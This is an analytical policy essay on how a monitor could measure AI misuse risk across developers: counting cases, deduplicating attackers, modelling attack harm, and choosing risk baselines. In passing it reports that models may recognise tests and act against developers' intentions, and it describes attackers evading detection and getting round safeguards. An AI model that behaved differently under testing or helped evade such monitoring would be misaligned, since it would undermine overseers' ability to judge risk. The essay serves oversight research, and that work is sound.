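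AISI's earlier internal tests had found a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. By July 2026 it had narrowed to between 4 and 7 months, and AISI thought in December that it had "broadly held". But risk can rise even if the lag stays the same. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and open-weight models have since been catching up with them. A monitor should therefore record both what the best open-weight model can do and how many months it is behind.

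The lag is also roughly how long safeguards on a new closed model can keep its abilities from becoming widely available. AISI describes this as time for defenders to prepare, but five months is short for an organisation that takes a year to replace old software. None of these estimates is specific to biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. A monitor would have to measure the lag for biological weapons separately.

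## Counting misuse across developers

Capability and safeguard tests measure what people could do with a model. A monitor would need records of real cases to learn what people actually do. AI companies, security firms, police forces, regulators and public databases each hold some of these records, but nobody has a count of all misuse.

### What each source records and misses

AI companies can observe misuse most directly, because they can examine what a suspicious user asked for and what the model did. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds suspicious activity through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who was behind it.

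The public sees only a selection of these cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the copying of its models. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and warned that they "aren't typical misuse". A monitor can learn from them how inventive attackers work, but not how common such attackers are.

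An AI company usually can't see what an attacker does with a chatbot's answer elsewhere. It can see much more when an AI agent carries out the attack, as happened in many of Anthropic's cases. In one Russian espionage operation, Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations the attackers had targeted.

Security firms and police start from the victim. They can establish the damage and sometimes the culprit, but they often can't tell whether AI helped. Google has evidence both from victims and from its own AI model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) drew on the company's own research, on Gemini, and on the work of Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins for clients. The November edition covers the misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini. Even with this evidence, Google has to qualify its claims. In May it reported the first case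 it had found of an attacker with a "zero-day" exploit, one for a flaw that has no fix yet, that it believes the attacker developed with AI.

Public incident databases mostly record harm that has already happened. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, noted that the AI Incident Database, set up by the non-profit Partnership on AI, held more than 2,000 reports. But it and similar databases covered only tangible harms from AI systems already in use, and left out near misses and vulnerabilities. A database with these limits would omit most of the attacks that companies stop. It would also need a rule for counting cases like the mass of images from Grok, which could be one incident or 1.8 million.

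Legally required reports could fill some of these gaps, but the first requirements covered models rather than misuse. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report on training, who held a model's files, and the results of safety tests. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules requiring developers to report certain serious incidents, which exclude most everyday misuse.

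### Figures that count different things

Most of the published figures come from the companies, which count accounts, clusters of accounts or whole networks. The table combines figures from OpenAI's reports and three other publications: Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

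| Company | Period or date of report | Unit | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2024 to October 2025 | Networks that broke its usage policies | Over 40 |
| Anthropic | March 2025 to March 2026 | Accounts banned for malicious cyber activity | 832 |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | Clusters of accounts in Chinese influence operations | 2 |
| OpenAI | Around 1 October 2026 | Accounts in one campaign to copy its model | Over 15,000 |
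| OpenAI | 8 October 2026 | Clusters of accounts in Russian and Iranian influence operations | 2 |

Adding up the last column would give almost 15,900, and the one copying campaign would make up 94% of it.

Equal counts can also cover very different cases. OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation has spread. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) puts one of the June operations in Category 1, meaning it stayed on one platform and reached no wider audience. OpenAI put October's Russian operation in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

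But a high rating doesn't mean that AI contributed much to the operation. Bot Mutiny reports that the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior. They ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of what it published seemed to be original work by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). A monitor therefore needs to record the size of the harm separately from how much AI contributed to it.

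### Definitions, detection and denominators

Each company counts breaches of its own usage policy, so it can change its count by rewriting the policy. Companies also classify the same behaviour differently. Anthropic lists model copying (training a new model on another model's answers) as an area of harm alongside biological misuse. Google (2026) calls it a type of corporate espionage and has traced frequent attempts to private companies. A monitor concerned with harm to the public would probably count copying separately, though it might still matter for total risk because the copy could have weaker safeguards than the original.

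Better detection can make misuse appear to rise when it is falling. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model in the first year and the company catches 10% of them. In the second year 800 people misuse it, but the company catches 20%. Its count rises from 100 to 160 while actual misuse falls by a fifth.

One remedy is for companies to run last year's detection tools on this year's activity and report both results. Another is to estimate the cases they missed from the overlap between two methods of detection. If one method finds n₁ accounts, the other finds n₂, and m accounts appear in both, the estimated total is

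n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose a company's automated tools flag 200 accounts and tips from outsiders identify 50, 20 of which the tools had already flagged. The estimated total is 200 × 50 / 20 = 500 accounts, of which the company has caught 230. The formula assumes that the two methods work independently. If both mostly catch careless people, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low, so a careful spy could be missing from both the 230 and the estimated 500.

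Companies also rarely publish the totals needed to calculate misuse rates. Mishcon de Reya highlights that about 560 of the 832 accounts Anthropic banned (67.3%) used AI to write malware and similar tools. But working out how common this is among all Claude users would require the number of active accounts and an estimate of the cases Anthropic missed.

Suppose company A bans 500 of its 5 million users and company B bans 300 of its 1 million. A has banned more users, but B's ban rate is three times as high. B may have a worse problem, or it may be detecting more of its misuse. A monitor would need counts to estimate total harm, rates to compare companies, and some measure of how much misuse each company detects to interpret either.

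### One attacker at several companies

Some attackers use several companies' models, as OpenAI has reported, so adding up the companies' figures counts those attackers more than once. Suppose three companies report 100, 80 and 60 attackers, for a total of 240. If 30 attackers appear in exactly two companies' figures and 10 appear in all three, the actual number of attackers is 240 − 30 − (2 × 10) = 190.

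Inconsistent names make the duplicates harder to find. Anthropic calls the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, while other investigators have linked it to Midnight Blizzard. In July 2026, Microsoft had already described the operation's method of stealing data from hotel guests, which it called CaptiveCrunch. Someone compiling cases from published reports could easily count this operation two or three times.

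The opposite mistake is also possible. Anthropic found several clusters of criminals who seemed to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. Each cluster used its own tools and methods, but Anthropic judged them to be part of one overall operation. A monitor could reasonably count one operation or several, if it always applied the same rule.

Attackers who split their work between companies can also prevent any of them from recognising the attack. In October 2025 OpenAI described a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models. The company that makes the video model might see only a harmless-looking request, while OpenAI never sees the video.

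Attackers can also disguise their activity as a legitimate customer's. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole API keys, the codes that connect a business's software to an AI model, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The activity came from a real customer's account, so matching the account's details with another company's records would have led investigators to the customer whose key was stolen.

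### Use that leaves no company record

If attackers move from closed models to open-weight models on their own computers, companies will report fewer cases even if misuse stays the same. The two Chinese operations that OpenAI disrupted in June 2026 used ChatGPT, and the company said it couldn't determine why they had chosen an American model. It had previously found that China's strategy for such operations emphasised locally run Chinese open-weight models, and if these operators switch to those, they will no longer appear in OpenAI's reports.

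Security firms can sometimes tell from an attack itself that it used an open-weight model. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* describes Google's November 2025 finding that some malware calls AI models, including the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, while it runs. This malware has to contain instructions for reaching the model, which investigators can find. Code that a model wrote in advance may not contain any such trace.

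A monitor would have to estimate misuse of open-weight models from evidence gathered from victims, seized computers and criminal forums. It should publish that estimate separately from the companies' figures, with a wider margin of error. Otherwise, a shift in misuse to open-weight models could look like a success for the companies' safeguards.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor. The group is also known as Jade Sleet, UNC4899 and Slow Pisces, according to *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* (Stone, 2026).

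EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) summarises the exchange's own account. In June an engineer looking for an AI coding product downloaded a tampered installer, which exposed information about the engineer and colleagues. In September a fake recruiter persuaded an engineer to download a coding assignment containing malicious code to a work computer. On 20 October the attackers used that computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two more engineers. On one of those devices they found a digital token that let them deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they emptied several Binance wallets.

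In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, said the hack was new in that the victim had AI, not the attacker. The other steps were a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and an overly broad permission, and Segal said that "none of it required a model". By contrast, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as saying that AI is "making hacking so much easier now".

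Both could be right, since attackers may use AI for work they could have done without it. Segal's argument is about what the theft required, so the hackers could still have used a chatbot, for example to write the recruiter's messages. Zhao's remark is about hacking in general and doesn't identify a step in this theft that depended on AI.

Under a broad definition, the theft is AI misuse because the attackers deliberately used an AI system to cause harm, so a monitor would add $6.3 billion to its total. If the monitor counted only harm that would not have happened without AI, it might add nothing, provided the attackers could have reached the two devices another way. The classification of a single case could therefore determine whether the year's losses appeared to rise sharply.

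The case seems best classified as a completed theft in which the attackers exploited the victim's AI tools, with the attackers' own use of AI recorded as unknown. The monitor should list the $6.3 billion under that heading and keep it out of any total for harm caused by AI until investigators establish how much the tools contributed to the theft. The case also provides little evidence about whether AI developers' safeguards are getting weaker, because the protections that failed on 20 October were probably Binance's limits on what its internal tools could reach. If those tools ran on a commercial model, its developer may have seen only requests from a legitimate customer.

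A monitor would also have to revise its records as evidence arrives. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. Four days later, the exchange described the role of its AI tools. Some evidence may never arrive. Segal points out that employees who suspect a fake job interview have a reason not to report it, because that means admitting they were looking for another job.

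### A minimum common record

Companies and public agencies could avoid some of these problems by recording every case in the same format. The table lists six basic fields and shows how the Binance theft might fit them.

| Field | What to enter | The Binance theft |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Start of the activity, its detection and any harm | June to 29 October 2026 |
| Type of harm | A category from a shared list, with the size of the harm | Theft of about $6.3 billion |
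| Model | Name and version, and whose access the attacker used | Binance's internal AI tools; any use of other models unknown |
| Safeguards in force | Filters, account checks and limits active that day, and which ones failed | Limits on the internal tools, to be established |
| Stage reached | Request refused, help received, attack attempted or harm done | Harm done |
| Links | Related activity at other companies | TraderTraitor; AI companies to check their records |

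The safeguards field would let a monitor check whether misuse rises after a company weakens a protection. The monitor would need the exact date of each change and the date of each case.

The stage field would separate failed attempts from successful ones. In June 2026 OpenAI's models refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. The attacker with the zero-day exploit got further and planned to use it widely, though Google may have prevented the attack. A government would learn very little from a count that gave the refusal, the exploit and the Binance theft equal weight.

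Two more fields would help with the problems of detection and classification. One would record how the company found the case, so that a monitor could tell when a new detection tool had raised the count. The other would record the investigators' estimate of how much AI contributed and their confidence in that estimate. Anthropic already tries to judge AI's contribution by looking at how much it increased an attack's speed, scale and depth.

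Part of this record comes from a 2024 proposal by Kolt and colleagues from universities, research organisations and Google DeepMind. Developers would report incidents and near misses, including who was involved, what caused them and how the developer responded. They would also report their safeguards and any safeguard failures. In biology, the reports would cover breaches of usage policies and the use of dangerous capabilities. The proposal has no field linking one developer's cases to another's, which a monitor needs to avoid counting the same attacker twice.

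Since then, the companies have built much of the investigative side. OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024, Anthropic published three in 2025 and a much longer one in September 2026, and Google updated its tracker in February, May and November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic also share intelligence with authorities and industry partners when they consider it appropriate. But the published reports have no common format, and each company chooses which cases to include.

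### Matching accounts across companies

Companies could identify shared attackers without giving one another lists of their users. In one case in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. If another AI company had banned an account with the same address, a monitor could match the two as follows:

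1. Each company investigates an account and bans it.
2. It converts the email address, phone number and other identifiers into codes, using a secret key that the companies share.
3. It sends the codes to the monitor with the common record.
4. The monitor looks for identical codes and grades each link as confirmed, probable or possible.
5. It counts linked records as one attacker and publishes a range that reflects the uncertain links.

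The same email address always produces the same code, so the monitor can spot a match without learning the address. Without the secret key, anyone could convert a long list of known addresses and look for matching codes. The monitor should not have the key, and the companies should not see one another's codes.

Suppose the monitor in the three-company example can confirm only half of the links, those for 15 of the attackers who appear at two companies and 5 of those who appear at all three. It would report between 190 and 215 attackers instead of 240.

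Attackers can avoid simple matches by using a new email address for each account. They can also use a VPN, a service that hides their internet address, as both Chinese operations did in June. Matching internet addresses would also be risky because thousands of unrelated people may share one VPN address. Investigators would often have to rely on behaviour instead. OpenAI connected one of the June operations to a wider network partly because accounts on X reposted each other's messages and quoted the same post within hours. It also found images that an earlier operation had shared, but did not consider this enough to prove a connection.

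### Objections to sharing the records

The privacy objection is that a monitor could become a government register of people who ask AI models suspicious questions. An automated filter may mistake security researchers, journalists and novelists for attackers. If companies acted on one another's bans, one mistaken ban could also lock an innocent person out of every major model.

The monitor could reduce these dangers by accepting only accounts that a person has investigated, receiving codes and short descriptions instead of conversations, and deleting them after a fixed period. It could also use matches only for counting and never send them to companies as grounds for a ban. That would prevent one company's mistake from getting a user banned by others, but it would let an attacker banned by one company carry on at another. Companies could still warn each other about serious cases, as they do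 now.

Developers may also worry about trade secrets. Kolt and colleagues argue that an incident report can describe the harmful use without revealing a model's design, training methods or data. They propose giving commercially sensitive information only to governments, and sharing information about risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts. A detailed account of how someone bypassed a safeguard would also show others how to do it, so the common record should name the failed safeguard and leave the method to a more restricted report.

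Reputation and legal liability are harder problems, because a company that looks for misuse more carefully will find more of it. Kolt and colleagues suggest hiding developers' names from one another but not from governments, protecting companies from liability that arises from their reports, and penalizing false or negligent reporting. A monitor could also run its own check by having testers imitate attackers and counting how many each company catches.

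Finally, each developer may hesitate to report unless its competitors do too. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers who contribute information should receive it. They also suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as they report in good faith. This could work for companies that value what others have learned about attackers. A developer that releases open-weight models and keeps no record of who uses them would have much less reason to join.

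## Combining the evidence into an estimate of total risk

Test scores, safeguard checks and case records come in different units, so a monitor needs a rule for combining them into an estimate of total risk. Ziosi and colleagues surveyed frontier AI risk management in April 2026 and found that rules for adding up AI risks are "often absent or left implicit". Developers mostly use their frameworks to decide whether each risk is acceptable by itself. A company might accept its biological risk and its cyber risk without considering whether the two together are acceptable.

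Other industries do combine risks. The simplest method is a weighted sum, in which the most important hazards count for more. Some methods also model how one risk affects another. Under a principle called "globally at least equivalent", a company may accept an added risk if it has reduced risk by at least as much elsewhere.

Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether these methods suit frontier AI, and they see several obstacles. AI risks include financial losses, deaths, discrimination and a decline in public trust, which have no obvious common unit. Some are also much easier to quantify than others. People use the same model in many settings, and one risk can make another worse. A single figure also discards information. A model that scored 9 out of 10 for biological risk and 1 for each of four other risks would average 2.6, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should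 make the whole model unacceptable.

A monitor that tracked only misuse would avoid some of these problems, since it could leave out discrimination and public trust. But it would have to combine risks across developers and types of harm.

### Multiplying the chances along an attack path

A scenario model estimates the harm from one kind of attack by following the attack from start to finish. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. All nine use the same formula:

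annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They built and ran the models in five steps:

1. Choose an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Split the attack into the steps it can't do without, such as getting into a network and running malicious code.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get little or no help from AI, using records of past attacks.
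4. Estimate the factors again for attackers whose AI can solve problems of a given difficulty on two tests of hacking skill.
5. Draw a value at random from each factor's range, multiply the values, and repeat many times to get a range for the harm.

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, where each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an attack has three steps and half of all attackers could complete any one of them. If success at each step were independent, 12.5% of attackers would complete all three, but if the same half succeeded at every step, 50% would.

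The estimated harm with the best AI of late 2025 was above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but think the models can help people compare risks and judge their direction.

Murray and colleagues also assumed that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, because determined people could still get around the safeguards of leading models. A monitor couldn't assume this, since weaker safeguards are one of the main changes it would be looking for. It would need to include the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, a factor that Murray and colleagues suggest adding in later work.

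Adding up the nine scenarios wouldn't give total cyber risk either. Murray and colleagues kept each one narrow to make it more accurate, so many attacks fit none of them. The sum might also count some attacks twice, because one scenario covers criminals who steal passwords and sell them to ransomware gangs, whose attacks could fall under a separate ransomware scenario.

### Asking experts

Many of these factors have little data behind them, so somebody has to guess. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, Murray and colleagues collected the guesses through a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, discuss them and then estimate again:

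1. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.
2. For each factor and level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them.
3. The experts discussed their estimates and reasons in an online workshop.
4. Each expert made a final set of estimates alone.
5. The researchers ran the model many times, using one randomly chosen expert's estimates each time, so the final range includes the experts' disagreements.

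The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert seems to have overlooked the no-AI baseline and gave a figure only a third of it.

Because a study like this takes weeks or months, Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts for the other eight scenarios. On small-business ransomware, which both the human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Both groups expected AI to increase the harm, but the increase estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times as large.

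Companies sometimes use much simpler surveys. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research as very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about them, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that this rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR considers such surveys hard to calibrate and didn't think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. A monitor could make the same mistake about misuse if it polled a few well-informed people without knowing how accurate their past estimates had been.

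### Following indicators without a probability

A monitor can also judge the direction of risk without estimating its size:

1. Choose at least one indicator for every factor in the formula, such as capability scores for the chance of success and the time testers need to defeat safeguards for access.
2. Record all of them on a fixed date.
3. Decide how large a change must be to count, so that random variation doesn't look like a trend.
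4. Repeat the same measurements and mark each factor as higher, lower or unchanged.

If at least one factor has risen and none has fallen, total risk has risen, whatever the numbers are. If some have risen and others have fallen, the monitor needs at least a rough idea of how much each has changed.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives separate trends for dangerous capabilities and for safeguards, and doesn't combine them into a probability of harm. Capabilities rose, but some companies' safeguards also took longer to defeat, so readers can't tell from these trends alone whether misuse risk went up.

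Indicators can also stop working once models score near the top of a test, because the test can no longer show a monitor that models have become more capable. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated in this way.

### An estimate for two developers

Suppose a monitor wants to estimate a year's losses from extortion attacks on small businesses by people using the models of two developers, A and B. The monitor has the following ranges, invented for this example, each with a 90% chance of containing the true value. For simplicity, assume each attacker uses only one model.

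| Factor | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who try the model | 800 to 1,200 | 400 to 600 |
| Share who get past its safeguards | 8% to 12% | 50% to 70% |
| Attacks each of them then makes in a year | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 2% to 8% | 2% to 8% |
| Loss per successful attack | $50,000 to $200,000 | $50,000 to $200,000 |

With middle values, 100 attackers get help from A (10% of 1,000) and 300 get help from B (60% of 500). If these 400 people each make 4 attacks, and 4% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $100,000, the losses come to $6.4 million. B accounts for three quarters of these losses even though it attracts half as many attackers as A.

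The losses would be about $0.5 million if every factor were at the bottom of its range and $72 million if every factor were at the top. Both extremes are very unlikely. If the errors in the factors are independent, the 90% range for the total is roughly $2 million to $22 million, so the upper end is still 11 times the lower end.

Suppose A then relaxes its filters, and new tests indicate that 16% to 24% of attackers get past them. At the middle of each range, A now helps 200 attackers instead of 100, and total losses rise by 25%. Across all combinations of values in the ranges, the rise is between 6% and 65%.

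If the number of attacks, their chance of success and the loss per success stay the same, they don't affect this percentage, because they multiply the total equally before and after the change. The monitor can then tell that losses have risen even if it doesn't know their size to within a factor of ten.

But suppose that small businesses also improve their defences that year, which cuts the chance of a successful attack by between 10% and 40%. The overall change could then range from a 36% fall to a 48% rise. The monitor would know that A's safeguards had weakened and that defences had improved, but not which had the larger effect.

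Whether total risk rises or falls can also depend on how the monitor values different harms. Suppose cyber losses fall from $10 billion to $8 billion a year, while the annual chance of a catastrophic biological attack rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If the monitor puts the cost of such an attack at $10 trillion, total expected losses fall by $1 billion a year. If it puts the cost at $50 trillion, they rise by $3 billion. A monitor would do better to report the two trends separately than to combine them into one number, because readers could not see how much that number depends on the value chosen.

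Even the method of estimation can change the apparent direction. In two of the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, harm seemed to fall when attackers used the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average. For quantities, Murray and colleagues calculated the average as

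(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

A range from 1 to 21 with a most likely value of 2 has an average of 5. If an estimator narrows the range to between 1 and 3, the average falls to 2, although the most likely value is the same.

### When several models share a weakness

Adding probabilities can mislead when one cause affects several models. Suppose five companies each face a 2% chance per year that someone publishes a trick that completely defeats their model's safeguards. Addition gives 10%, but the chance that at least one model fails depends on how much the weaknesses overlap.

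| Source of the 2% risk | At least one model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| A separate weakness in each model | 9.6% | About 3 in a billion |
| Half from a shared weakness, half from separate ones | 5.9% | About 1% |
| One weakness shared by all five | 2% | 2% |

In each case, an average of about 0.1 models fail per year, so adding the probabilities gives the right average. But the sum overstates the chance of at least one failure when the models share a weakness, and it doesn't give the chance that all five fail in the same year. If attackers switch easily between models, one failed model may be enough for all of them, so the monitor should worry most about the chance of at least one failure. If they mostly stay with the model they know, a year in which all five fail would be far worse than a year in which only one does.

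The same problem arises within a single attack. When an attacker can try two ways to complete a step, Murray and colleagues treat them as independent. If each works half the time, this gives a 75% chance that at least one works. But if the same defence blocks either both or neither, the chance is only 50%.

A monitor could measure some of this overlap by testing every trick that works on one company's model against all the others. It would also need to check its own estimates for shared errors. In the example with developers A and B, the monitor used the same figure for loss per attack for both, so any error in that figure wouldn't average out as more developers were added.

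### How hard the estimate is for one company

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes one of the most detailed published attempts to rate a catastrophic AI risk. Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". The rating does not cover deliberate misuse. Anthropic bases it on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

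METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. A rating that depends on limited capabilities could soon go out of date as the models improve.

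Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. The internal version included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government with only the public version would have been too confident in that monitoring.

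Better access helps, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. METR later examined extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from automated research was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

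*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, notes that Anthropic treated misuse involving chemical and biological weapons less formally than misalignment. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic found a gap in one of its automated filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and then retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". During those months, any estimate of total misuse risk that assumed the filter was working properly would have been too low.

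METR has also run a pilot assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot shows that competing developers will sometimes cooperate with the same outside assessor, but it too covered misalignment, not misuse by customers.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not give a figure for overall risk, although Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content. It discusses misuse, malfunctions and wider social effects separately. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel.

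Bengio and colleagues find that individual cases of crime using AI are well established, but that data on its overall prevalence and severity remain limited. They also report that experts disagree widely about how likely losing control of AI is, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes them calling the overall trajectory of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain".

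The lack of an overall figure doesn't show that a monitor would fail to produce one. Bengio and colleagues were summarising scientific evidence and couldn't require companies to hand over confidential records. A monitor with such records could probably better estimate the risk from common crimes such as fraud. For a biological catastrophe, which may never appear in company records, the monitor would still have to rely heavily on expert judgement.

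### Could a bad estimate be worse than none?

One objection to publishing a total is that people would trust it too much. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when used to compare different kinds of risk. If a monitor announced losses of $6.4 million, ministers might treat the figure as a measurement, and companies might argue that it was low enough for them to take a little more risk.

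However, companies already make decisions that require an estimate of total risk. OpenAI must judge the effect on overall risk before it uses its competitor clause, and Anthropic must judge industry-wide risk to know whether some of its reporting duties apply. If total risk is too uncertain for a public body to estimate, a company with a commercial interest in the answer shouldn't rely on its own estimate to justify weaker safeguards.

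This reply doesn't make the monitor's estimate any more accurate, and an official figure could mislead more people than a company's private judgement. The monitor should therefore publish ranges and assumptions, and report the size of the risk separately from its direction. In the example with developers A and B, the monitor could report, before businesses improved their defences, that annual losses were probably between $2 million and $22 million before A relaxed its filters. It could add that they had since risen by 6% to 65%, provided that attackers' habits and victims' defences hadn't changed.

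Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. She is writing about loss of control, which she thinks has no settled methods of measurement, but the point applies to misuse too. Murray and colleagues publish uncertain numbers partly so that experts can find exactly where they disagree. If a critic thought that 20% of the extortion attacks succeed, instead of 4%, they could put that figure into the model. The estimated losses would grow fivefold, but the percentage rise after A relaxed its filters would stay the same.

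## Deciding how much total risk is too much

An estimate of total risk leads to action only if someone has decided how high the total may go. A government could set that limit relative to a fixed date, such as 2023, or to what developers are doing now. It could also set an absolute limit.

These limits can lead to very different results. In the first invented example, 12 in 1,000 attackers succeed with the models of 2023, and 31 in 1,000 succeed with a new model. Each of the next twenty models raises that number by one. The table applies three arbitrary limits to those twenty models.

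| Type of limit | Rule | First model to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | At most 20 more successes than in 2023 | The second |
| Moving baseline | At most 2 more successes than with the best model already available | None |
| Absolute ceiling | At most 40 successes | The tenth |

### A fixed baseline

A fixed baseline exposes slow growth in total risk, such as the forty 3% steps described earlier, because every increase counts from the same starting point. European railways use one for whole countries. Under an EU decision published on EUR-Lex, the first common safety targets should draw on national railways' existing targets and performance, so that safety doesn't fall in any member state.

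In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum objected that one developer may be unable to sustain a fixed standard alone. This objection is much weaker if a government applies the standard to every developer.

A harder problem is that the baseline may have been too dangerous to begin with. Under European rules, railway companies assess the risk of changes to the existing system, and van Veen (2014) points out in *Is it safe enough?* that this presumes the existing system is safe. Nobody has established that the AI models of 2023 were safe. A fixed baseline for total harm could also let developers add risk whenever other people reduce it. If businesses improved their defences enough to halve the losses from cyberattacks, developers could double the risk from their models without exceeding the baseline.

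Even if the baseline date is fixed, a developer could raise the limit by retesting old models. Old models often do better with newer software tools, so a retest might raise the 2023 figure from 12 to 18 and the limit from 32 to 38. The monitor should therefore fix the test results and methods as well as the date.

A company can also use a fixed baseline for one decision and a moving one for another. The Frontier Model Forum's report describes how Anthropic measured a model's dangers before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, while its competitor clause at the time let the required safeguards depend on other developers.

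### A baseline that moves

Alaga and Chen's 2025 workshop paper, *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, examines the choice of baseline. Ziosi and colleagues cite it for the worry that absolute risk could rise undetected. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, apparently the same paper under another title, draws the distinction described earlier. A post-AI baseline moves up with the most dangerous models available, so measuring against it can miss a gradual rise like the one in the table. The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use and be more open about what drives the risk.

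This kind of comparison is still in use. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues advised developers to compare open-weight releases with existing tools and proprietary models, and considered the added risk minimal if a release only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. They would reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for open-weight models that surpass the best closed models. This approach would catch a sudden jump in capability but could miss a long series of small increases.

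*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects using all available models as a baseline for comparison, because models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread and can cause significant harm. Using models that rivals are expected to release as the baseline could be worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might then act recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

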